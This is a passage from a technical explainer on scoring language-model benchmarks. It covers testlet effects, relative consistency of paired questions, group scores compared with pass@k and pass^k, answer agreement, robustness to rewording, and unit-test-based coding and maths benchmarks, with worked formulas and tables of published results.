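When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as ability increases above difficulty. The formula assumes that two candidates of equal ability have equal chances on every question. That assumption is doubtful when several questions share a reading passage, since a candidate who misreads the passage may lose marks on all of them. To account for this, Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, added a term for each set of questions that share material, which exam designers call a testlet. They applied the model to results from the SAT, a US university entrance exam, and warned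 that ignoring testlets makes an exam's measurements look more precise than they are.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, applied a version of this to 17 language models that were marking students' short science answers. Student answers to the same exam question form a testlet, and the model's chance of marking one correctly depends on

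- ability of the model − difficulty of the student's answer + effect of this testlet on this model

in place of the simple difference between ability and difficulty. A difference of 2.2 gives a 90% chance. With a testlet effect of −1, the chance falls to 77%, and the chance of getting four such answers right falls to 35%. With an effect of +1, the figures are 96% and 85%.

Cong and colleagues require the 17 models' effects on each testlet to average zero. If a testlet is hard for all the models, this constraint attributes that to the difficulty of its questions, and the testlet effect measures only how much better or worse one model does on it than the others. An evaluator with a single model cannot separate the two, because raising the difficulty of every question in a testlet by 1 and the model's testlet effect by 1 leaves all the predictions unchanged. Even with 17 models, the difficulty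 estimates are noisy. When Cong and colleagues estimated difficulty separately from two halves of the models, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.79.

This approach can also miss a skill that every model tested lacks, because the questions that need it will just look hard. Results from people can help, as they did with *NaturalBench*.

### Relative consistency

The distance from the baseline doesn't show how easily chance could have produced it, but a measure that Johnson and Marasović proposed, relative consistency, does. It is the probability that the same number of right answers, placed at random among the questions, would complete no more groups than the model did. A value near 100% means the model's right answers fall in the same groups more than chance would explain.

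The calculation for pairs involves counting arrangements. Let n be the number of pairs, a the number of right answers and c the number of complete pairs. C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x.

- All ways to place the right answers: M(a) = C(2n, a)
- Ways that complete exactly c pairs: m(c, a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c)
- Relative consistency: add up m for every possible number of complete pairs up to and including c, and divide by M(a)

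The three factors of m correspond to three choices. C(n, c) counts the ways to choose the complete pairs. The remaining a − 2c right answers must all be in different pairs, and the next factor counts the ways to choose those pairs. The power of 2 counts the ways to choose which question in each of those pairs was answered correctly.

In the example of ten questions in five pairs, the model with seven right answers completed two pairs. There are 120 ways to place seven right answers, of which 80 complete two pairs and 40 complete three, so the model's relative consistency is 80 ÷ 120, or 67%. The model with four right answers also completed two pairs, the most it could have managed, so its relative consistency is 100%.

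With more pairs, the measure becomes more sensitive. Johnson and Marasović compare two imaginary models on 100 pairs:

| | Accuracy | Group score | Possible range | Independence baseline | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 65% | 45% | 30–65% | 42.3% | 93.0% |
| Model 2 | 75% | 55% | 50–75% | 56.3% | 37.1% |

Model 2 is better on both ordinary scores, and Johnson and Marasović say that anyone choosing a model to use should prefer it. But a researcher comparing two training methods might want to know which one makes a model more likely to get related questions right together. Model 1 does better on this measure, scoring 2.7 points above its baseline, while Model 2 scores 1.3 points below its own.

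Those distances are small for such different values of relative consistency. Random placement rarely moves the number of complete pairs far from its average, so a few extra pairs change the value a lot. The measure also depends on the size of the benchmark. With 1,000 pairs and the same percentages, Model 1's relative consistency would be above 99.9% and Model 2's would be about 2%, even though neither model's behaviour had changed. Relative consistency is like a significance test in this respect, and a value of 100% doesn't mean that a model has a strong tendency to get whole pairs right.

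Johnson and Marasović also consider a simpler measure, the group score's position between its lowest and highest possible values. Model 1 is 43% of the way up this range and Model 2 is 20%, and both figures would be the same with 1,000 pairs. Johnson and Marasović prefer relative consistency because it shows whether a model is above or below chance.

They acknowledge that their count treats all questions as equally hard. Real questions vary in difficulty, which can greatly raise relative consistency. Suppose a model has a 95% chance on each question in 50 easy pairs and a 35% chance on each question in 50 hard ones. Its accuracy will be about 65%, like Model 1's, but it will complete about 51 pairs, which gives a relative consistency above 99.9% even though the model has shown no special grasp of any pair.

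Formulas for larger groups exist, but Johnson and Marasović advise against using them in most cases, because a strong link between two questions can give the whole group a high value even if the other questions are unrelated to those two. They recommend pairs in which only one question has a certain feature, such as a negation.

### Published results recalculated

Johnson and Marasović applied their measure to four of the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues published. In the table, accuracy is the average for the original and altered questions. The formulas for pairs above give the baseline and the correlation from the accuracy and group score.

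| Task | Pairs | Accuracy | Group score | Baseline | Correlation | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does a prepositional phrase attach to? | 150 | 55.3% | 17.3% | 30.6% | −0.54 | about 0% |
| Does a statement support a claim? | 217 | 88.0% | 78.8% | 77.4% | 0.13 | 97.6% |
| How does a rule in a text apply to a new situation? | 974 | 40.1% | 17.6% | 16.1% | 0.06 | 97.8% |
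| How long or how often do everyday events happen? | 646 | 26.0% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 0.06 | 95.2% |

Two of the models have almost the same group score, 17.3% and 17.6%, for nearly opposite reasons. The parser in the first row is much more accurate than the model in the third row, but it tends to repeat its choice, which spreads its right answers over different pairs. This produces a negative correlation within pairs, which the beta-binomial model cannot represent because it allows groups to differ only in their success rates.

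The other three values correspond to group scores only 1.2 to 1.5 points above the baseline, so they are less impressive than they look. Johnson and Marasović take the last row as a sign that the model has generalised well within the few cases it gets right. The data support this somewhat better than their own calculation does. The model got 38.0% of the original questions right and only 14.0% of the altered ones, so if its errors were independent, it would get both questions right in 5.3% of pairs, not 6.8%. It actually did so in 8.0% of pairs, which means that when it got the altered question right, it also got the original right more than half the time. This could still be because some pairs are easier than others.

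Johnson and Marasović also looked at work by Dua and colleagues (2021), who trained a model on whole groups of related questions instead of one question at a time. With ordinary training, accuracy was 65.7% and the group score was 52.1%. The best new method raised these to 76.6% and 64.7%. Relative consistency was 100% in both cases, and Johnson and Marasović present this as the right way to improve. But the baseline rose by more than the group score did, from 43.2% to 58.7%, and the correlation fell from about 0.40 to 0.34. Higher accuracy can account for the whole improvement in the group score. Relative consistency could not show this because, with 844 pairs, it was already at its maximum.

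Their third case is CondaQA, a reading test about negation. Each original question has one variant that rewords the negation, one that changes what it applies to, and one that removes it. Johnson and Marasović paired the original with each variant separately. For one model with ordinary training, accuracy was almost the same on all three kinds of pair:

| What the variant does to the negation | Accuracy | Group score | Relative consistency |
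|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords it | 66.3% | 58.2% | 100% |
| Changes what it applies to | 66.8% | 42.9% | 17.1% |
| Removes it | 67.1% | 42.4% | 10.1% |

Accuracy explains little of the gap of about 15 points between the rewordings and the other variants. When a model repeats its answer, the correlation rises on rewordings and falls on edits that change the right answer. A high correlation among rewordings may therefore reflect agreement more than understanding, and evaluators should not compare it directly with the correlation among variants that change the right answer.

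Small differences in relative consistency on this test mean little. With another training method, the group score for the second kind of pair stayed at 42.9% while accuracy fell to 66.3%, and relative consistency rose from 17.1% to 30.4%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 196 pairs, so the whole change came from two fewer right answers out of 392.

### How many answers were right in each group

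A group with three right answers out of four gets the same group score as one with none. Reporting how many groups have each number of right answers requires no extra marking. The table again uses the beta-binomial model, with 90% accuracy and groups of four, to show the expected percentage of groups with each number of right answers.

| ICC | All four right | Three | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
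| 0 (baseline) | 65.6 | 29.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 17.7 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 80.6 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The group score rises down the table, but so does the number of groups in which the model gets every question wrong. With accuracy fixed, a model can pass more groups only by concentrating its errors in fewer groups. Someone who looked only at the group score would prefer the model with an ICC of 0.5 to the one at the baseline, without learning that it gets every question wrong in 3% of groups. It may still be the better model if its user can find out which groups it fails.

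The counts of mistakes per group also distinguish models with the same accuracy and group score. Suppose two models each make 40 mistakes on 100 groups of four questions and pass 70 groups. The first misses one question in 20 groups and two questions in ten. The second misses one question in 25 groups and three questions in five. The second model has five topics that need attention, while no topic stands out as clearly for the first.

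Near misses, or groups with exactly one wrong answer, are useful to look for. When errors are independent and accuracy is 90%, about 85% of failed groups are near misses. The share falls to 65% with an ICC of 0.2 and to 43% with an ICC of 0.5. Kelly and colleagues found that 61% to 85% of failed groups were near misses for their twelve best models, which fits the weak correlations they measured. A near miss could be a one-off mistake, or the missed question could be a harder variant than the rest. To tell which, an evaluator has to check which question the model got wrong and whether other models got it wrong too.

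Groups in which every answer is wrong are informative because independent errors rarely produce them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives an example with groups of judges instead of questions. Nine language models judged the same set of about 1,000 items. All nine were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item.

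## How group scores differ from pass@k, pass^k and agreement

A near miss on a single run could be a lasting weakness or a one-off slip. To find out which, an evaluator can ask each question several times, and the answers then form a grid. Here is an invented one for a group of four questions, with four attempts at each:

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | right | right | right | right |
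| Variant 1 | right | wrong | right | right |
| Variant 2 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Variant 3 | right | right | right | right |

The model got 12 of 16 answers right, so its per-item accuracy is 75%. Four other scores use different parts of the grid:

- pass@k requires at least one right answer in a row. All four rows have one, so pass@4 is 100%.
- pass^k requires every answer in a row to be right. Two rows qualify, so pass^4 is 50%.
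- The group score requires every answer in a column to be right. Only attempt 3 qualifies, so it is 25%.
- Family pass^k requires the whole grid to be right, so here it is 0%.

The columns are arbitrary, because nothing connects the first attempt at the seed with the first attempt at a variant. An evaluator could form a column from any one answer in each row. Averaging over all 256 possible columns gives 100% × 75% × 25% × 100%, or 18.75%, which is a steadier estimate of the group score than the 25% from the original columns.

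### Estimating the scores from a few attempts

Evaluators often make more than k attempts and use all of them. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a question and c of them succeed. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of those attempts. In C(n − c, k) of these the model fails every time, and in C(c, k) it succeeds every time. So:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

The benchmark's score is the average over its questions. An evaluator estimates family pass^k for a group by multiplying the pass^k estimates of the group's questions.

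Suppose a model makes six attempts at a question and five succeed. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six attempts. Every selection contains at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 contain no failure, so pass^4 is 5 ÷ 15, or 33.3%.

It is tempting to take the observed success rate and raise it to the fourth power, which gives (5/6)^4, or 48.2%. This naive estimate is too high on average. To see why, suppose the model's true success rate on the question is exactly 5/6, so its true pass^4 really is 48.2%. The evaluator doesn't know this and sees only six attempts, which will come out differently each time:

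| Successes in six attempts | How often this happens | C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4) | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 40.2% | 33.3% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 6.7% | 19.8% |
| 3 or fewer | 6.2% | 0% | 6.3% or less |
| Average | | 48.2% | 57.2% |

The naive estimate is nine points too high on average because, with a fourth power, a lucky set of attempts raises the estimate more than an unlucky set lowers it. The same shortcut makes pass@k too low. For a single question, the unbiased formula can only give 0%, 6.7%, 33.3% or 100% here, so it becomes useful when averaged over many questions.

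### Three models with 75% accuracy

Suppose three models each get 75% of answers right on groups of four questions. The first always fails the same question in each group and gets the other three right. The second has a 75% chance of being right on every attempt at every question. The third always gets every question right in three groups out of four and every question wrong in the rest.

| Pattern of errors | pass@4 | pass^4 | Group score | Family pass^4 |
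|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails one question per group | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Fails at random | 99.6% | 31.6% | 31.6% | 1.0% |
| Always fails one group in four | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The model that fails at random has by far the best pass@4. A user who can recognise a right answer would nearly always get one from it within four tries, but more tries don't help with a question that a model always fails. For a user who will act on every answer without checking it, pass^4 is more relevant, and the model that fails at random has the lowest pass^4.

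Both of these scores consider each question alone, so they can't distinguish the model that fails one question in every group from the model that fails one group in four. The group score can, because it is 0% for the first model and 75% for the second. But a group score of 31.6% could come from random errors or from a model that always completes the same 31.6% of its groups. Only the full grid distinguishes these cases, giving 1.0% for random errors and 31.6% for the consistent model.

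When the number of attempts equals the number of questions in a group, the true group score cannot exceed the average pass^k. This follows from the standard inequality that the product of four numbers is at most the average of their fourth powers. The two scores are equal only if the model has the same chance of success on every question within each group, as the random model does. A large gap therefore means that some variants are much harder for the model than others in the same group, a difference that one-attempt scoring can't establish.

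### Where pass^k came from

pass@k suits programming, where tests can pick out the one attempt that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wanted a score for customer service, where every customer needs a correct result. They introduced pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k".

The benchmark tests agents, language models that can use software tools to carry out a task. The agent works for an imaginary shop or airline, with a database and a list of company rules, while a second language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but will settle for whichever saves more money. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and its replies contain the required facts.

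OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the 115 shop tasks. Its pass^8 was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, the independence baseline for eight attempts would have been about 2%. It must therefore have been almost certain to succeed at some tasks and almost certain to fail at others, as with groups of unequal difficulty.

The simulated customer's wording also changes between attempts for the same request. Repeated attempts at a task in this benchmark therefore include some of the variation that other benchmarks introduce through variants of a question. A low pass^8 could mean that an agent acts differently in identical conversations, or that it handles some phrasings of the request but not others.

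pass^k is still in use. *T1-Bench* (2026) reports it beside pass@k for agents that have to reproduce every required tool call. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts later versions of the customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass@1 to measure how well success repeats. For the random model with 75% accuracy that ratio is 56%. It would be 100% for a model that always solved the same tenth of the tasks and nothing else, so it is no use without pass@1 beside it.

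The terms pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) describe GPT-4o's 25% as "pass@8". That can't be right, because the model's pass@1 is 61% and extra tries can't lower the chance of at least one success. Their tests of ten open models did confirm that p^k, where p is the success rate, is an unreliable substitute for measuring pass^k directly.

### Repeated runs in 2026

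Newer agents still vary from run to run. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, repeated tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments, five times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, completed all five repeats on 87 tasks:

| | Tasks or runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed at least once (pass@5) | 24 of 87 tasks | 27.6% |
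| Passed on an average run (pass@1) | | 19.3% |
| Passed every time (pass^5) | 12 of 87 tasks | 13.8% |

Half of the tasks that this model could pass, it passed only some of the time.

The researchers also compared five models on 50 tasks, sorting each run into pass, partial credit or fail. Over five runs, the share of tasks that moved between these bands ranged from 18% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Sonnet 4.6. This share measures agreement, because a task that fails all five times counts as stable. In the separate campaign over the 87 tasks from which the 50 came, only 25.3% moved under the same settings, so five runs are evidently too few to measure a model's instability precisely.

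On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Sediqin and colleagues used five public runs per task. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 of 66 tasks on its first run, but it failed 21 of those 43 at least once in the other four runs. Some decline was inevitable because selecting first-run passes also selects for luck, but almost half is a lot for one of the strongest models of the year.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, report both pass@3 and pass^3 for 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Each model made five attempts per task. In most rows below, the model wrote its program in one go. In the others, it could run and revise the program.

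| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 95.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.0% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, with revision | 85.9% | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 70.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with revision | 57.6% | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra writing, Fable 5.1 testing | 92.9% | 97.6% | 88.8% |

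Among models writing in one go, Gemini 4 Argon leads on pass@3 and Fable 5.1 leads on pass^3. Argon solved every task at least once, while Fable failed every attempt at one of the plate-bending tasks. But Fable succeeded on all five attempts at 13 tasks, compared with 12 for Argon. With only 17 tasks, each task is worth almost six points, so these rankings could easily change on a larger set.

Revision raised both pass@3 and pass^3 for Opus 5. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it raised pass@3 by ten points but left pass^3 about the same, so the model solved more problems at least once in three attempts but about as many as before in all three.

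A high pass@3 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three programs is right, and the agents were often bad at that. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 wrong programs that agents had submitted after running their own checks. In 73.1% of cases the checks missed relevant conditions, and in 28.5% they contained the same mistake as the program. Having a second model do the testing (last row of the table) gave the best results on both scores, though the researchers call that experiment exploratory.

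Some of the 17 tasks are in effect question groups. Three ask for the same plate-bending function, and three for the same function modelling how a material comes apart along an interface. Within each family, the tasks differ in how many ready-made helper functions the model receives. Hamdi and colleagues scored every task separately, but their counts also allow a group score. Two of the families come close to the invented patterns of always failing one question and failing irregularly:

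| | Successes on the three tasks | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, plate bending | 5, 5 and 0 of 5 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, interfaces | 3, 2 and 5 of 5 | 66.7% | 96.7% | 36.7% | 24.0% |

The two rows have the same pass@1, but only Fable's result looks like a missing ability. Fable could assemble the plate solver from parts but never wrote all the parts correctly itself. Argon solved the interface task every time without helpers and failed more often with them, so its errors don't look like a missing ability.

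### Between one success and all

Like the group score, pass^k gives no credit for near misses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed G-Pass@k, which lets the evaluator choose how many of the k attempts must succeed. The threshold τ is the required share, and m is τ × k rounded up to a whole number. Then:

- G-Pass@k = the sum, over every j from m to k, of C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) ÷ C(n, k)

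Each term is the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains exactly j successes. The score equals pass@k when τ is just above zero, because one success is enough, and pass^k when τ is 1. Suppose a model succeeds on three of six attempts and k is 4. All 15 possible selections include at least one success, 12 include at least two, 3 include at least three, and none includes four. The score therefore falls from 100% to 80%, 20% and 0% as the required number of successes rises from one to four.

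BMCA, which Cavalin and colleagues used on medical questions, relaxes the group score by allowing errors on some of the variants. G-Pass@k is similar but allows errors on some of the attempts.

The researchers sampled 48 answers to each question in a new set of competition mathematics problems and calculated the scores for k = 16. The first column below gives accuracy when the model always picks the most probable next piece of text. o1-mini didn't allow this, so its figure is the average of 20 attempts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

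| | Accuracy | At least 8 of 16 | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.1% | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 74.1% | 76.3% | 67.3% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.1% | 55.9% | 47.3% | 31.0% |
| Mistral Large | 41.6% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |

Mistral Large trailed Gemini 1.5 Pro by more than 17 points on accuracy but scored slightly higher when all sixteen attempts had to succeed. It solved fewer problems, but it solved most of those nearly every time. A reader who saw only the all-sixteen score would think the two models were about equally good and miss the many problems that Gemini got right on more than half of its attempts.

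To avoid relying on one threshold, Liu and colleagues also average the scores at every threshold from nine to sixteen successes out of sixteen. Gemini leads again on this average, 44.3% to 36.4%. The average is reasonable for comparing models, but less useful to someone deciding whether to rely on one, because that person probably has a particular tolerance for failure.

### Agreement without correctness

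Unlike the scores so far, agreement doesn't need an answer key. This makes it easier to measure, but a model can score high by repeating the same wrong answer.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models each multiple-choice question in a general-knowledge test ten times. They counted a model as sure if it chose the same option at least nine times. These are the results for three mid-sized open models at a temperature of 0.7:

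| | Accuracy | Sure | Sure and right | Sure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.7% | 98% | 70% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 96% | 79% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 82.5% | 91% | 79% | 12% |

Ranking the models by agreement exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy. Mixtral's answer to a question almost never changed, and it was consistently wrong on 29% of the questions. Llama and Qwen were consistently right equally often, and the difference in their agreement comes from questions that Llama got wrong every time.

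Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 cut a smaller Llama model's sure answers from 79% of questions to 50%, while its accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%. Agreement at the higher temperature was better evidence that the model knew the answer, since 86% of its sure answers were right, compared with 73% at the lower temperature.

When each group consists of rewordings with one right answer, agreement equals the group score plus the share of groups in which the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so the group score can't exceed agreement.

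### What rewording does to a benchmark

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the recent studies of rewording, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, and gave all the versions to 34 models. They used each model's most probable answer, which removes most of the randomness between attempts.

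On average, models gave the same answer to all six wordings of about 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Paraphrasing usually lowered accuracy too. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on typical mixtures of paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had seen some of the older benchmarks during training, but their evidence is weak because the relation they found with the benchmarks' age was not statistically significant. No person had checked the paraphrases, so some of the disagreement may come from questions whose meaning changed.

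Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.79, so the more accurate models tended to change their answers less. Among smaller models, the correlation was −0.51. The researchers were unsure why small models that changed their answers less also tended to be less accurate.

Their table of accuracies suggests a likely reason. Four of the weakest models score the same as one another on each of the six benchmarks, always between 22% and 27%, as they would if they all chose the same option number for every question. Such a model would have perfect agreement but low accuracy, and a few of them would be enough to pull the correlation down.

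The models' ranking hardly changed with the wording. This can be consistent with the finding in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) that a single kind of change altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any swap between any two models, and a rank correlation above 0.9 among 34 models of very different ability leaves room for many swaps between neighbours. *Brittlebench* also tested changes other than rewording, including typos, extra spaces, and quotation marks or blank lines around the question. Padding with quotation marks and blank lines disturbed the order most.

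The damage to accuracy varied with the type of change as well. These are the drops, in percentage points, from the clean question to the worst change of each type, averaged over six benchmarks:

| | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
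| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure in the table is the worst change in its category, so the table doesn't show the effect of a typical typo. Paraphrases did little harm to most models. A language model wrote them, and Romanou and colleagues point out that it may have tidied the questions into a form that is easier for other models to answer.

They also split the variance in correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Their brittleness score is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between versions. If the versions of a question are treated as a group, this score equals one minus the intraclass correlation. It was about a half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. Correctness was therefore still strongly correlated across versions of a question,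 much more so than within groups in *Humanity's First Exam*.

This experiment makes one attempt per version, so it fills only one column of the grid. A model that gets a question full of typos wrong might also have failed the clean version on another try. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the second part as an upper limit on the effect of wording. Splitting that part further would require several attempts at every version.

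### Does accuracy make agreement redundant?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that researchers should worry less about measuring this kind of robustness separately, because once a task is easy for a model, it is easy however it is presented. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions that differed in wording, temperature, worked examples or added noise. They counted a question as robust only if all 24 outputs matched.

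Across combinations of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On a set of film reviews, where the models scored 95% to 97%, all 24 outputs matched for 81% to 94% of questions. If each output had independently had a chance of being right equal to the model's overall score, all 24 would have been right for only 33% to 54% of questions.

That comparison shows less than it appears to because, like the independence baseline, it ignores differences in difficulty. A model can beat it just by always getting the same few hard reviews wrong. The 92.4% also depends heavily on the choice of datasets, which range from nearly solved ones to GPQA's very hard science questions. Almost any two measures of success will rise together across that range.

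Someone choosing between models usually compares them on the same task, where their robustness can differ widely. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in performance, but the larger was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mention such cases as exceptions to the trend, and caution that they tested only classification tasks and no closed models.

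If the argument holds in general, a group score made from rewordings will rank models in mostly the same order as accuracy does, and the extra questions will add little to a leaderboard. They are worth including when models are close in accuracy, as the two gpt-oss models were. The argument is not a reason to drop variants that change the right answer, because a model can give the same answer to all 24 rewordings of "Which is longer, the Nile or the Thames?" and still answer wrongly when "longer" is changed to "shorter".

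## Coding benchmarks: every test, and every related problem

Coding benchmarks apply the all-or-nothing rule in two ways. Most run a program on many inputs and accept it only if every result is right. A few also ask the model to write a separate program for each of several related problems, and check whether all the programs are right.

Requiring a program to pass every test affects a good model differently from requiring the model to solve every related problem. A correct program passes any number of valid tests, so adding more doesn't change its result. But the model has to write a new program for each related problem, and it could make a mistake in any of them.

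### One program, all its tests

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and made pass@k a standard metric. The model receives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. The evaluator runs the function against unit tests, about eight per problem on average, and counts it as correct only if it passes all of them. Codex, the OpenAI model presented in the paper, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each.

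APPS, a larger benchmark from the same year, also gives partial credit. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from websites for coding practice and contests. They report strict accuracy, the share of problems for which the program passes every test, beside the average share of tests passed. The two scores were far apart for GPT-Neo, the best model they tested:

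| Level | Average share of tests passed | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 14.7% | 3.9% |
| Interview | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| Competition | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| All problems | 10.2% | 1.1% |

The model passed about one test in ten but solved only about one problem in 90. Some of the passed tests may reflect real progress, such as a program that works on everything except very large inputs. But if a problem asks for "yes" or "no", a program that always prints "no" passes every test where "no" is correct, which also raises the average.

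Strict accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a wrong program can pass every test if there are only a few. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happened on HumanEval. Their tool, EvalPlus, prompts ChatGPT for awkward inputs, automatically alters them to make many more, and runs a checked reference solution to get the expected results. This gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests.

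In one problem, the function has to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then removed duplicates in a way that could scramble the order. The order happened to stay correct on the original tests, but when both lists were 6, 8, 1, the program returned 8, 1, 6.

With the extra tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 20 of the 145 programs that HumanEval had accepted were wrong. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, scored lower than ChatGPT on the original tests (71.3% to 73.2%) but higher on the larger set (67.1% to 63.4%). EvalPlus also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions.

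All three benchmarks have been superseded. By 2024, leading models solved more than 90% of HumanEval, and evaluators had moved on to repairs in real software projects. In SWE-bench Verified, the best known of the newer benchmarks, a model receives a project's code and a report of a fault. Its repair must pass the tests that came with the original human repair, as well as older tests that check the rest of the project still works. Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, wrote on Hacker News in April 2026 that the best score had reached 93.9%, and called the benchmark saturated. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI no longer recommends either benchmark, largely because of faults in their tests.

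### Unit tests for mathematics

In *UTMath*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied unit tests to mathematics. They had noticed that a model could solve a problem and then fail the same problem with a different number. So they asked the model for one program that solves the problem for any number, and ran that program on many numbers instead of asking the model again for each one.

The problems come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work that lists sequences of whole numbers with a definition and the first terms of each. One entry that Yang and colleagues use as an illustration contains the numbers that are not the sum of the divisors of any number. The number 7 is not in the sequence, because the divisors of 4 are 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. No number has divisors that add up to 5, so 5 is in it. Building the benchmark took several steps:

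1. Yang and colleagues took 23,238 of the encyclopedia's principal sequences and removed those that were finite, needed new mathematics to extend, had no program or formula, or required no real reasoning. This left 1,053.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the terse definitions as full questions, and people checked that the meaning had not changed.
3. The terms listed in the encyclopedia became the easy tests.
4. For the hard tests, they ran the encyclopedia's own program for the sequence to see how many terms it could compute in ten seconds, up to a million, and added the last ten.

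Each problem has 68 tests on average, and a model solves it only if its program passes them all. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest score, solving 32.57% of the problems when asked to work through the mathematics before writing any code. It solved 29.34% when asked to do both at once. The models date from 2024, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

GPT-4o solved 34.95% of the problems when tested on the listed terms alone, but 26.93% when the tests included the late terms. For each of the eight models compared this way, between a sixth and just over a quarter of the programs that passed on the listed terms failed on the late terms.

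Some of those programs may have been correct but too slow. A program could test whether a number belongs to the divisor sequence by adding up the divisors of every smaller number. This method is correct and fast enough for the first few dozen terms, but it could run out of time on much later ones. Yang and colleagues want to penalise such programs because they regard an efficient solution as a sign of better reasoning. The score therefore reflects both correctness and speed, and they acknowledge that it depends on the computer running the tests.

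In UTMath, the model writes one program per problem and a computer runs it, so a failure can't be a slip in the model's arithmetic, as it can when a model answers each question itself. But because all 68 tests check the same program, they can't show whether the model would write a correct program for a slightly different problem.

### A hundred versions of one problem

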